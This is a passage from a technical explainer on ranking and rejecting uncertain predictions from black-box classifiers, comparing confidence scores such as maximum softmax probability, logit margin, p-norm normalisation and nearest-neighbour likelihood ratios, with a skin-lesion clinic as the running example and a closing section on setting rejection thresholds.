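One weakness of the method is that the norm uses absolute values. In the toy example, the two unlikely diagnoses of photograph A, at −3.25, each add more to the norm than the close rival at 2.75. With two classes, the method can't rank inputs at all. The centred logits are always $+m/2$ and $-m/2$, where $m$ is the margin, so the score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input. Cattelan and Silva tested the method on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and on photographs of pets. Their results may not carry over to a clinic with five or six diagnoses.

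### When the interface returns only probabilities

Many interfaces return the softmax probabilities but not the logits. A complete list of probabilities is enough for everything above except maximum logit and energy. The logarithm of a probability is $\log p_k = z_k - c$, where $c$ is the input's energy and is the same for every class. Subtracting the mean removes $c$, so the centred log-probabilities equal the centred logits. Photograph A's log-probabilities are −0.31, −1.31, −7.31 and −7.31, with a mean of −4.06. Centring them gives 3.75, 2.75, −3.25 and −3.25, the same as its centred logits. The logit margin is $\log(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$, and temperature scaling can use the log-probabilities in place of the logits.

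The $p$-norm can't be computed from a truncated list of probabilities. Suppose the interface returns only the top two of four probabilities, 0.70 and 0.20. The clinic can work out that the other two sum to 0.10, but not what each one is. If each is 0.05, the score with $p = 4$ is 0.94. If one is 0.0999 and the other 0.0001, the score is 0.51, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number that shifts the mean and increases the norm. Rounding can also make the score impossible to compute, because a probability rounded to zero has no logarithm.

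MSP needs only the top probability, and the logit margin needs only the top two, so both can still be computed from a truncated list. Temperature scaling needs the full list for an exact value, but the missing classes matter less at low temperatures. At $T = 0.5$, the two versions of the example give similar values, 0.916 and 0.907.

### The benchmark of 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva compared these scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from public repositories. They split ImageNet's validation images at random into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated every experiment on ten such splits. The table gives the NAURC of two networks, chosen because MSP ranks errors very badly on one and well on the other. The last column is the average reduction in NAURC over all 84 networks, counting a reduction of 0.01 or less as zero because the user is assumed to keep MSP in that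 case.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average gain, 84 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | baseline |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Gini score | 0.449 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
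| Maximum logit after centring and $p$-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the $p$-norm cut NAURC by about 62%, from 0.440 to 0.169. The logit margin achieved most of that reduction without tuning. On VGG16, no method made a noticeable improvement, and both the margin and the $p$-norm made the ranking worse. The raw maximum logit was the worst score in the table for both networks, but centring and normalising it made it the best score for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

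Of the 84 networks, 58 improved considerably and the other 26 did best with MSP. The methods largely helped the same networks. Cattelan and Silva also tried formulas with more parameters, including a temperature that varies with the entropy of each prediction. Its average gain was 0.063, larger than with a single temperature but smaller than with the $p$-norm.

Tuning $p$ needs few labels. The $p$-norm came close to its best result with fewer than 500 images on ImageNet, less than one for every two classes, and with fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. When the tuning set shrank from 5,000 images to 500, the $p$-norm's average gain fell from 0.069 to 0.067, while that of the AURC-tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Choosing among a few whole numbers leaves less room for overfitting than choosing among 300 temperatures. Tuning adds little as long as $p$ is large, since a fixed $p$ of 5 for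 every network gave a gain of 0.068, compared with only 0.015 for the familiar $p = 2$.

These averages are slightly optimistic because Cattelan and Silva count gains on the test images, which assumes the user always knows when a new score helps and when to stay with MSP. A clinic has to make that choice using its own tuning photographs and will sometimes choose wrongly.

The benchmark also shows that the choice of score can affect how classifiers compare. With MSP as the score, ResNet-34 had 73% accuracy and a NAURC of 0.19, while the larger ResNet-50 had 81% accuracy and a NAURC of 0.32, so the more accurate network appeared worse at detecting its own errors. Tuning the score lowered ResNet-50's NAURC to 0.17. Across all 84 networks, ranking by tuned AURC gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy, and the gains from tuning persisted on corrupted images. A buyer who compares vendors'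 classifiers without first tuning the score for each one therefore risks turning down a good classifier because of a bad default score.

### Underconfidence and label smoothing

Cattelan and Silva's results contradicted the common explanation that overconfidence is why a network's confidence scores fail to identify its mistakes. Networks that gave most images an MSP close to 1 tended to rank their errors well already. The networks that post-hoc tuning improved had more moderate scores, and tuning pushed those scores towards 1. On the examples they plotted, the scores before tuning were lower than the accuracy warranted. Cattelan and Silva had initially expected large logits to mark the regions where a network had overfitted, and normalisation to help by penalising predictions there.

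One form of underconfidence would produce this pattern. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives slightly too much probability to hundreds of classes that have no real chance of being right. Together, these small excesses lower MSP by amounts that vary between images for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. The margin, a low temperature and a large $p$ all reduce the influence of those classes, which would explain why they help the same networks.

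Cattelan and Silva name label smoothing and mixup as plausible causes. Label smoothing trains a network on softened targets. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target for the labelled class is 0.9001 instead of 1, and the target for each other class is 0.0001 instead of 0. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Both methods train a network to avoid extreme probabilities, and label smoothing explicitly rewards it for giving some probability to every wrong class.

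The evidence against label smoothing is indirect. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2022 paper by Zhu and colleagues that found both techniques harmful for detecting misclassifications, but they describe the root causes of underconfidence as still under investigation. Their benchmark uses existing pretrained networks, which differ in architecture and size as well as in training. Isolating the effect of label smoothing would require training the same network with and without it and comparing the rankings. The clinic can ask the vendor whether the classifier was trained with label smoothing. If it was, the clinic would have a reason to expect gains from the margin or the $p$-norm, but would still have to test them on its own photographs.

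### Calibration and ranking

Rabanser and Papernot trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-100 and other image datasets, and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the ranking of errors largely unchanged. This seems to conflict with the benchmark, where the right temperature more than halved NAURC on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

Some calibration methods transform a single score, such as MSP, while others transform the logits. Isotonic regression applies a non-decreasing function to a single score, so it can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two predictions. Histogram binning sorts the scores into a few intervals and gives every score in an interval the same value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for rejection because the choice among tied predictions becomes effectively random. Temperature scaling works on the logits, so with three or more classes the new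 MSP depends on more than the old MSP. This is why a temperature of 0.25 could move photograph B above photograph A, which no increasing function of MSP could do.

Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this with an example. An input with logits (−2, −3, −3) has an MSP of 0.576, against 0.512 for one with (0, −0.1, −3). At a temperature of 3 the values are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. They argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs change order only at isolated temperatures where their MSPs are equal. That is true of any one pair, but moving the temperature from 1 to 0.4 can reorder every pair with a crossing point in between, and a set of 5,000 images contains more than twelve million pairs. Many such swaps evidently affected the results for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

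Rabanser and Papernot tuned the temperature to calibrate probabilities, while Cattelan and Silva tuned it for AURC. When Cattelan and Silva tuned it for likelihood instead, EfficientNet-V2-XL improved only to 0.351, compared with 0.196 when they tuned it for AURC. They also measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On their ImageNet classifiers it was 0.131 for plain MSP, 0.030 with the likelihood temperature and 0.104 with the AURC temperature. The likelihood temperature therefore gave the best-calibrated probabilities but ranked predictions less well than the AURC temperature.

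Differences between the networks probably account for the rest. Rabanser and Papernot trained their MSP baselines with ordinary cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels. As Cattelan and Silva point out, fully minimising this loss during training also optimises the temperature, so post-hoc tuning has little to correct. Such networks would behave like VGG16 in the benchmark. A buyer who does not know how the vendor trained the classifier cannot tell in advance which finding applies.

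Optimizing for calibration on the accepted predictions can raise their error rate. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers two groups of predictions, both with a stated confidence of 0.7. The first group is right 99% of the time and the second 70%. A selector optimized for calibration rejects the first group and keeps the second. That may be sensible for someone who acts on the probability itself, but the clinic would be sending its most reliable diagnoses to the dermatologist.

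If the dermatologist wants to see a probability next to each accepted diagnosis, the clinic can rank by whichever score works best and then convert that score to a probability with a strictly increasing function fitted to observed accuracy. The conversion doesn't change the ranking.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

Even with the best score in the benchmark, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a NAURC of 0.169, well above the perfect value of 0. Rabanser and Papernot ask where the remaining shortfall comes from. A perfect ranking would accept every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the accuracy of this ideal ranking at coverage $c$ is 1 up to $c = a$ and $a/c$ beyond. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the rule's actual accuracy. In the earlier example with ten predictions, seven of them right, the ideal accuracy at 70% coverage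 is 100% and the actual accuracy is six in seven, a gap of 14 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the ideal is 87.5% and the actual accuracy is 75%, a gap of 12.5 points. The area under the gap is the numerator of NAURC.

The ranking error and sampling noise mentioned earlier are two of the five terms in their upper bound on the gap, as measured on $n$ test examples:

$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \text{Bayes} + \text{approximation} + \text{ranking} + \text{statistical} + \text{miscellaneous}.$$

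The Bayes term is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs. Some lesions look the same in a photograph whether or not they are malignant, so no score can separate the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones. The approximation term reflects how far this classifier falls short of the best possible one. The ranking term compares the average true chance of being right over the share $c$ of inputs where that chance is highest with the average over the inputs the rule accepts. The statistical term is the sampling noise, and the last term covers imperfect optimisation, changes in the data and smaller effects such as tied scores.

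The bound does not divide the gap into exact shares, and its terms interact. The formal definitions also capture the idea behind them only roughly. In the two-class version, the approximation term is at its maximum when the classifier is certain and correctly predicts the negative class, and zero when it is certain but wrongly predicts the positive class. The terms are more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. With the classifier fixed, the clinic can reduce the ranking term by choosing a better score and the statistical term by labelling more photographs. It can reduce the Bayes and approximation terms only with better photographs or a better classifier.

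That floor can be high. Rabanser and Papernot tested a small version of Google's Gemma 3 language model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with MSP as the score. The area under the gap was 0.107 on the full exam, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answer. Agreement can also be low because a question is hard, so the comparison mixes noise in the answers with the limits of the model. Most of the gap on the noisiest questions may remain whatever formula is applied to the outputs.

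In the image experiments, averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap more than any adjustment of a single network's outputs. A clinic with access to only one black-box classifier cannot use this method.

### A procedure for choosing the score

MSP is the natural starting point because it needs no tuning and was already the best choice for 26 of the 84 networks. The clinic can test the alternatives on labelled photographs in an afternoon:

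1. Set aside part of the calibration set for choosing the score, and leave the rest untouched for the threshold. A score that looks good on the photographs that selected it will look slightly too good there.
2. Record the logits, or the full list of probabilities, for each tuning photograph and mark each predicted diagnosis right or wrong.
3. Compute the NAURC of MSP and of the logit margin. If the list of probabilities is incomplete, stop at these two.
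4. If there are more than a few classes, compute the $p$-norm score for whole values of $p$ up to 10, or just for $p = 5$ if labels are scarce. An AURC-tuned temperature is worth adding when there are several thousand labels.
5. Switch from MSP only if another score lowers NAURC by more than about 0.01, the cut-off in the benchmark. Cattelan and Silva found differences below 0.003 invisible on the curve.

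With a thousand photographs and a hundred mistakes, a difference of 0.01 in AURC can easily be luck, because a few confident errors can account for much of the total. Resampling the tuning photographs with replacement a few hundred times, and counting how often the new score has the lower AURC, gives a rough idea of how far to trust the difference. If the clinic already knows that the dermatologist can review 30% of the cases, it should also compare the scores' error rates at 70% coverage. If no score is clearly better, the clinic should keep MSP.

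## Getting a score when outputs are limited or extra data are available

Every score so far needs at least the top probability for each prediction. If the clinic's vendor returns only the name of the most likely diagnosis, the clinic can still build a confidence score by sending more queries or by using its own archive of labelled photographs. Another vendor might expose the network's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores. The table lists the options from least to most access, and a clinic with the access in one row can also use the options in the rows above it.

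| What the interface returns | Single query | Repeated queries | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | None, except a language model's stated confidence | Agreement across altered copies or repeated samples | Neighbours in a separate embedding; a second model that predicts errors |
| Top few probabilities | MSP, logit margin | Movement of the top probabilities across copies | Error predictor that also uses these probabilities |
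| Full probabilities | Entropy, Gini score, $p$-norm with a fixed $p$ | Movement of the whole distribution across copies | Tuned temperature or $p$; Dirichlet wrapper |
| Internal features | Nothing further | Nothing further | Distances to past correct and wrong predictions |

### Agreement across altered copies

If the classifier returns only a label, the clinic can mirror a photograph, blur it slightly or raise its contrast, send each copy to the classifier, and count how many copies get the same diagnosis as the original. These changes should not affect the correct diagnosis, so if a copy gets a different one, the classifier was probably close to giving the original a different diagnosis too.

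Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) made early use of image transformations for this purpose in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They made five copies of each image by mirroring, blurring, converting to grey, raising the contrast and adjusting the brightness curve. Their method needs more than labels, because it collects the class scores for the original and the copies, keeps the largest few, and passes them to a small neural network trained to predict whether the classifier is wrong. The scores can be softmax probabilities, but logits worked consistently better.

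On STL-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten categories, MSP had an AUROC of 0.807. The error-predicting network reached 0.813 with the original image's logits alone and 0.846 with all five copies, so the copies accounted for most of the gain over MSP. On ImageNet, with a more accurate classifier, adding the copies raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.875. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tried a score that needs no training, the distance between the softmax distributions of the original and one copy. This score had an AUROC of 0.809 with a mirrored copy, about the same as MSP, but only 0.708 with a grey copy.

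A count of matching labels discards most of the information in those class scores, so it will probably rank errors less well. It is also coarse, since five copies allow only six possible scores. If 80% of photographs get full agreement, no threshold can bring coverage below 80% without rejecting everything. More copies give finer scores, but each one requires another query.

The method fails when the classifier gives every altered copy the same wrong diagnosis. This can happen because many developers train on mirrored and recoloured images so that such changes won't affect the network's output. An alteration can also remove evidence. Colour matters in diagnosing skin lesions, so turning a photograph grey may change a correct diagnosis. The clinic should test each alteration on labelled photographs and keep only those that change wrong diagnoses more often than right ones.

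### Neighbours in a separate embedding

The clinic can avoid extra queries by looking up similar past cases. An embedding model is a network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs get similar numbers. The clinic runs a publicly available embedding model and the vendor's classifier over its archive once and stores the results. For a new photograph, it finds the 20 nearest archived ones and counts how many the classifier diagnosed correctly. It can also count how many have a confirmed diagnosis that matches the new prediction. If the classifier predicts melanoma, but only 9 of the 20 neighbours were melanomas and the classifier was right about only 12 of the 20, the clinic has good reason to refer the case.

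The evidence for neighbour scores is not encouraging. In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) combined nine kinds of uncertainty measure in a wrapper called SPROUT. One measure runs the classifier on an input's 19 nearest neighbours and counts how many get the same label as the input. In a random forest trained to combine the measures, this one had the lowest importance (0.004 out of a total of 1), and it was among the slowest to compute. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) say that a 2018 "trust score", which compares a prediction with the distances to examples of each class, proved ineffective on high-dimensional images.

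Zoppi and colleagues measured distances between the raw inputs, which were mostly rows of sensor or network data, so we can't tell from their result how well a good image embedding would perform. An embedding may group photographs by lighting or skin tone when the classifier's errors depend on something else. A photograph unlike anything in the archive still has 20 nearest neighbours, which may all be irrelevant, so the clinic should record how far away the neighbours are as well as what happened to them.

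### A second model that predicts errors

The separate rejector described earlier, which learns to predict whether the frozen classifier is right, also works when the classifier returns only a label. In that case, its inputs are the photograph (or its embedding) and the predicted diagnosis.

Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021), in *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference*, studied which inputs are most useful for predicting how well a model will do on each image. They worked mainly with object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image. Summaries of the detector's outputs, such as its average confidence, were generally more informative than properties of the image, such as its size or range of colours, so a label-only interface leaves out the most useful inputs.

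A simple error predictor, boosted decision trees with about a dozen hand-picked inputs, did best in most of their tests, ahead of models that received the full outputs. When few labelled images were available, dropping the two inputs that were hardest to estimate helped more than adding rotated and cropped copies of the images, which give the predictor no new kinds of content to learn from.

The clinic can also train a second classifier to diagnose the lesions and treat disagreement with the vendor's classifier as a warning. In SPROUT, measures of agreement with such checking classifiers had a combined importance of 0.58. Another measure, with an importance of 0.29, does not use the main classifier and instead checks whether decision trees trained on different subsets of the input measurements agree with one another. MSP and entropy together contributed only 0.06. These figures are rough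 because importance is split among overlapping measures, but they suggest that the other classifiers added much more than the main classifier's own probabilities.

Zoppi and colleagues trained the forest on results from 29 datasets and tested it on four others. For a decision tree that detects network intrusions, SPROUT rejected about 12% of predictions and halved the number of accepted errors. Selective risk fell from 14.8% at full coverage to about 8.4%, but two in five of the rejected predictions were correct. In the best case, a logistic regression with a 22.6% error rate, SPROUT rejected every error and almost no correct predictions.

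These results may not carry over to the clinic. Most of the datasets were tabular, and on such data a boosted-tree checker can easily match or beat the main classifier. A checker trained on a few thousand skin photographs would probably be weaker than the vendor's network, and many disagreements between them would then be the checker's mistakes. If the checker were the better classifier, the clinic should consider using it for the diagnosis instead.

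Any error predictor learns where the classifier went wrong on old data. Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested theirs on a mixture of ordinary STL-10 images and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classifier's categories. Trained only on STL-10, it had an AUROC of 0.825, hardly better than MSP's 0.818. Adding images from a different unfamiliar dataset to its training raised its AUROC to 0.898. Similarly, if a clinic changes its camera, an error predictor may be confidently wrong on the new photographs.

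### A wrapper for class probabilities

Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2019), in *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability*, consider a company that buys a sentiment classifier trained on one kind of review and uses it on another. The interface returns a full list of class probabilities $y$. The wrapper treats $y$ as the centre of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with parameters

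$$\alpha = \beta y.$$

This distribution has mean $y$ for every $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ makes it narrower. For a review with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger probability has a standard deviation across random draws of 0.12 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.04 at $\beta = 50$. A small neural network, trained on labelled reviews from the new domain, computes $\beta$ from the review's text. The wrapper then draws several lists of probabilities, averages them and uses the entropy of the average as its measure of uncertainty.

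The table shows the percentage of accepted predictions that were correct in each of the four transfers tested. SST-2 is a set of film reviews, and the last two rows use Amazon product reviews.

| Trained on | Used on | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | SST-2 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 93.6 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 82.1 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| Electronics | Music | 90.4 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
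| Music | Electronics | 79.9 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 90.5 |

Rejecting 10% of the predictions raised accuracy by 3.4 to 5.9 points, somewhat less than the four to eight points Mena and colleagues claim in their text. They report that the wrapper beat the entropy of the raw probabilities in all four cases.

It is not obvious why it should. The mean of the draws is $y$ whatever $\beta$ is, so averaging enough draws gives back the original probabilities and entropy. $\beta$ can affect the score only through the randomness of a limited number of draws. The wrapper also needs many labels. Its training sets contained 14,000 to 186,000 reviews from the new domain, enough for the company to train its own sentiment classifier. The experiments do not include a plain error predictor trained on the same reviews, which would have shown whether the Dirichlet distribution helps.

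In *Uncertainty-based Rejection Wrappers for Black-box Classifiers* (2020), the same researchers extended the approach to interfaces that return only a label and tested it on images as well as text.

### Scores for language models used as classifiers

A language model can also work as a classifier. Suppose the clinic sends referral letters to one through a vendor's interface and prompts it to choose one of several urgency levels. The model replies in text, but the clinic can get a confidence score along with the reply.

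Some interfaces return the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) it produced. The clinic can use the probability of the label's tokens as a score. *CLSGen* (2026) lists two limitations of this score. It depends on how the model splits labels into tokens, and it does not reflect the whole reasoning process. For example, if the model first writes a paragraph concluding that a letter is urgent, the label "urgent" will then have a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was poor.

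If the interface returns only text, the clinic can ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 along with the label. This stated confidence tends to be too high. The clinic can also send the same letter several times, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the answers agree. This costs more and doesn't detect errors the model repeats every time.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that studies define the same terms differently, which makes published comparisons of these scores hard to combine. One study averages log-probabilities over the tokens of the answer, and another uses the whole generated response. A third estimates the label's probability from ten samples because token probabilities were unavailable, so its "label probability" measures agreement among those samples.

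*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares the scores under one set-up, using Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on four datasets. It measures ranking by AUROC and by the average accuracy of accepted predictions across all coverages. Token probabilities scored 1.0 point higher than stated confidence on average accuracy but 3.8 points lower on AUROC, so which looks better depends on the metric.

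Stated confidence was very coarse, with 92% of scores falling on the five most common values. The paper therefore uses the token probabilities of the digits in the stated number. For example, the model may state 90 in two replies but give the digit 9 a probability of 0.95 in one and 0.55 in the other. Using these probabilities reduced the share of scores on the five most common values to 1% and beat both simpler scores on both metrics. Average accuracy was 0.736, at 1.7 times the cost of asking for the label alone. Sampling the stated confidence repeatedly gave 0.734 at 6.8 times the cost, and 45% of the scores still fell on five values. Another sampling method cost four times as much as the label alone and reached only 0.683.

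More capable models still produce tied scores. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that even frontier-class models gave only 2 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a threshold. It recommends token probabilities with temperature scaling wherever the interface provides them, since they need only one call per input. For models with less than about 85% accuracy, combining ten queries often improved both the ranking and the number of levels, but at ten times the cost.

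Ties limit the coverage a clinic can choose. Suppose that, out of 1,000 letters, the model outputs a confidence of 95 for 550, 90 for 300, and lower values for the rest. A threshold can give a coverage of 55% or 85%, but nothing in between. If the staff can review 300 letters, the clinic has to accept half of those at 90, and choosing them at random would not separate likely errors from correct answers. To rank them, the clinic could query the model again on only those 300 letters. Five more samples of each would take 1,500 calls, instead of 5,000 for all the letters.

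### The likelihood ratio of correct and wrong predictions

Access to internal features makes another kind of score possible. Heng and Soh start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it labels wrongly. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the lemma says that the one accepting the fewest wrong predictions puts a threshold on the ratio

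$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

Bayes' rule connects this to the probability that a prediction is correct. If $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy and $q(x)$ is the probability that its prediction for $x$ is correct, then

$$\frac{q(x)}{1 - q(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

The factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the same for every input, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by $q(x)$. With 80% accuracy, that factor is 4. If correct predictions are three times as dense as wrong ones at an input, the odds that the prediction is right are 12 to 1, or a 92% chance. If correct predictions are half as dense as wrong ones, the odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

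The best possible ranking is therefore the one that Chow's rule and its later variants already use. The ratio offers a new way to estimate this ranking, from where past correct and wrong predictions lie. It also implies that MSP gives the ideal ranking if it equals the true probability of being correct. The logit margin gives nearly the same ranking if, in addition, the runner-up holds nearly all of the remaining probability.

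To estimate the two densities, Heng and Soh run the classifier on labelled examples and split them into $N_c$ correct and $N_w$ wrong predictions. Each example becomes a point in the $d$-dimensional space of the network's features. For a new input, let $u_k$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest correct example and $v_k$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest wrong one. A ball of radius $u_k$ contains $k$ of the $N_c$ correct examples, which gives the density estimate

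$$\hat p_c = \frac{k}{N_c V_d\, u_k^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The estimate for wrong predictions has the same form. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{\hat p_c}{\hat p_w} = d\,(\log v_k - \log u_k) + \log\frac{N_w}{N_c}.$$

Only the expression in brackets varies between inputs, so it can serve as the score, called Δ-KNN. An input at distance 0.4 from correct examples and 0.6 from wrong ones scores 0.41, while one at distances 0.6 and 0.5 scores −0.18. In practice, the score uses the average of the logarithms over the nearest 25 or so examples in each group, which works slightly better than using one distance.

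The estimate approaches the true ratio only when $k$ is large but still a tiny fraction of each group. A clinic with 100 recorded mistakes would be far from meeting this condition, since the nearest 25 would be a quarter of all its mistakes and might look nothing like the new photograph.

A variant called Δ-MDS replaces the neighbour distances with distances to Gaussian distributions, fitted separately to the correctly and incorrectly classified examples of each class. The user can add the logit margin to either score, multiplying the margin by a weight chosen on validation data so that neither term dominates.

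### Results with CLIP and other classifiers

The main experiment uses a version of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. The table gives AURC in hundredths, and lower values are better. Every row after the first mixes ordinary ImageNet images with images from a changed version of the dataset.

| Test images | MSP | Logit margin | Δ-KNN | Δ-KNN plus margin |
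|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.08 | 4.83 | 4.60 | 3.98 |
| Newly collected photographs | 9.39 | 5.27 | 4.99 | 4.36 |
| Sketches | 12.3 | 6.84 | 7.55 | 6.13 |
| Corrupted images | 15.1 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Artistic renditions | 2.00 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.77 |
| Difficult natural images | 2.29 | 1.59 | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| ObjectNet | 8.87 | 7.73 | 8.52 | 7.14 |

The last three sets cover only some of the ImageNet classes, and CLIP classifies among only those, so the rows are not comparable. Within each row, the combined score is the best of the four. An ordinary nearest-neighbour score, which measures only the distance to the training data, had an AURC of 10.5 on ImageNet. Separating the correct examples from the wrong ones cut that by more than half.

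Most of the improvement over MSP comes from switching to the margin, which needs no features or labels. On ImageNet, this switch accounts for 4.25 of the combined score's 5.10 reduction in AURC. The margin alone also beat Δ-KNN on four of the six changed sets. Heng and Soh did not tune the temperature or test the $p$-norm, so the scale of CLIP's logits may explain some of MSP's poor performance.

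Results for other classifiers vary more. EVA is a large image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 is a smaller and older one, and DistilBERT is a small language model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

| Classifier and test data | MSP | Logit margin | Δ-KNN | Δ-KNN plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet | 3.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.31 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9.67 | 8.61 | 15.3 | 8.48 |
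| ResNet-50, sketches included | 23.4 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 24.3 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT, shifted reviews | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 13.8 |

For EVA, adding the nearest-neighbour score to the margin barely helps, although Δ-MDS plus margin does a little better at 2.26. On ResNet-50, Δ-KNN alone is much worse than MSP, possibly because the wrong examples come from the network's own training set, where its mistakes may differ from those it makes on new images. CLIP has less of this problem because it did not train on ImageNet's labels. With sketches included, plain MSP had the lowest AURC of all the scores Heng and Soh tested on ResNet-50, although they say that their methods outperform every baseline on that network.

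On the Amazon reviews, MSP did better than the margin, and adding MSP to Δ-MDS did best (11.9 on ordinary reviews and 13.6 on shifted ones). A clinic that combines scores should therefore start with whichever output-based score works best on its own data. The methods also helped when the test sets contained unknown classes. For CLIP, the average AURC over four such sets was 11.6 with MSP, 9.73 with the margin and 8.31 with the combined score.

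The gains depend on the number of labelled examples. With the whole ImageNet training set, Δ-KNN plus margin had an AURC of 3.98. Half the data gave the same result, a tenth gave 4.17, and a hundredth gave 4.58. With a thousandth, about one image per class, the AURC was 4.81, essentially the same as the 4.83 for the margin alone. Δ-MDS plus margin needs more data because it fits clusters for each class. With a hundredth of the data, its AURC was 10.5, worse than MSP.

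### Using the ratio without internal features

The method cannot be used as tested on a strict black box, because its distances come from the classifier's internal features. The derivation works for any list of numbers computed from the input, so the clinic could try Δ-KNN with a separate embedding model and its own labelled archive. At best, the resulting score would be optimal among scores that use only that embedding. If the embedding leaves out whatever causes the classifier's errors, the score cannot separate those errors from correct predictions. Heng and Soh tested only features from the classifiers, so their results do not show how well a separate embedding would work.

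The ratio can be misleading for new data even when the features are good. If the clinic's new camera produces photographs unlike any in the archive, the nearest correct and wrong examples may be at distances of 10.3 and 10.4. The score is then about 0.01, the same as for a photograph at distances of 0.50 and 0.505, in a region where the archive has many examples and correct and wrong diagnoses mix. Dividing one density by the other hides how far the new photograph is from everything in the archive. A separate limit on the distance to the nearest archived photograph would detect this case, but the clinic would then have two thresholds to set.

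## Setting the threshold

A confidence score only ranks predictions, so the clinic still has to choose the score below which a photograph goes to the dermatologist. The right method for choosing it depends on whether the clinic starts from the cost of a rejection, the number of cases the dermatologist can review, or a maximum error rate among accepted diagnoses.

### Cost, coverage and risk targets

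An organisation can set the threshold from a rejection cost if it can put a price on both errors and rejections. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to sort claims. A wrongly sorted claim costs 500 euros to put right, and a rejected claim goes to a manual check that costs 25 euros, so a rejection costs 0.05 times as much as an error. If the scores were true probabilities, Chow's rule would set the threshold at 0.95. If the score is not a probability, as with the logit margin, the insurer can rank a set of labelled claims by score and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost. In effect, it keeps lowering the threshold as long as the classifier gets fewer than one in twenty of the next claims wrong.

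The clinic has no such prices. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the similar example of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver.

A fixed coverage suits an organisation with limited reviewing time. It is also the usual target in research, according to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. If the dermatologist can review 30 photographs in every 100, the clinic collects the scores of recent photographs and sets the threshold at their 30th percentile. The photographs don't need labels, so the clinic can use thousands of them. The resulting coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 scores and about 0.6 with 5,000.

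Reviewing capacity is usually a daily limit, but the number of low scores varies from day to day. If a clinic can review 30 of the 100 photographs it receives each day, a threshold that rejects 30% on average will exceed that capacity on about 45% of days by chance alone. To exceed it on only one day in twenty, the clinic would have to reject only about 23% on average. If the results can wait until evening, the clinic can instead rank the day's photographs and refer the 30 with the lowest scores. This keeps the workload constant, but whether a photograph is referred then depends partly on what else arrived that day. Neither the fixed threshold nor the daily ranking limits the error rate.

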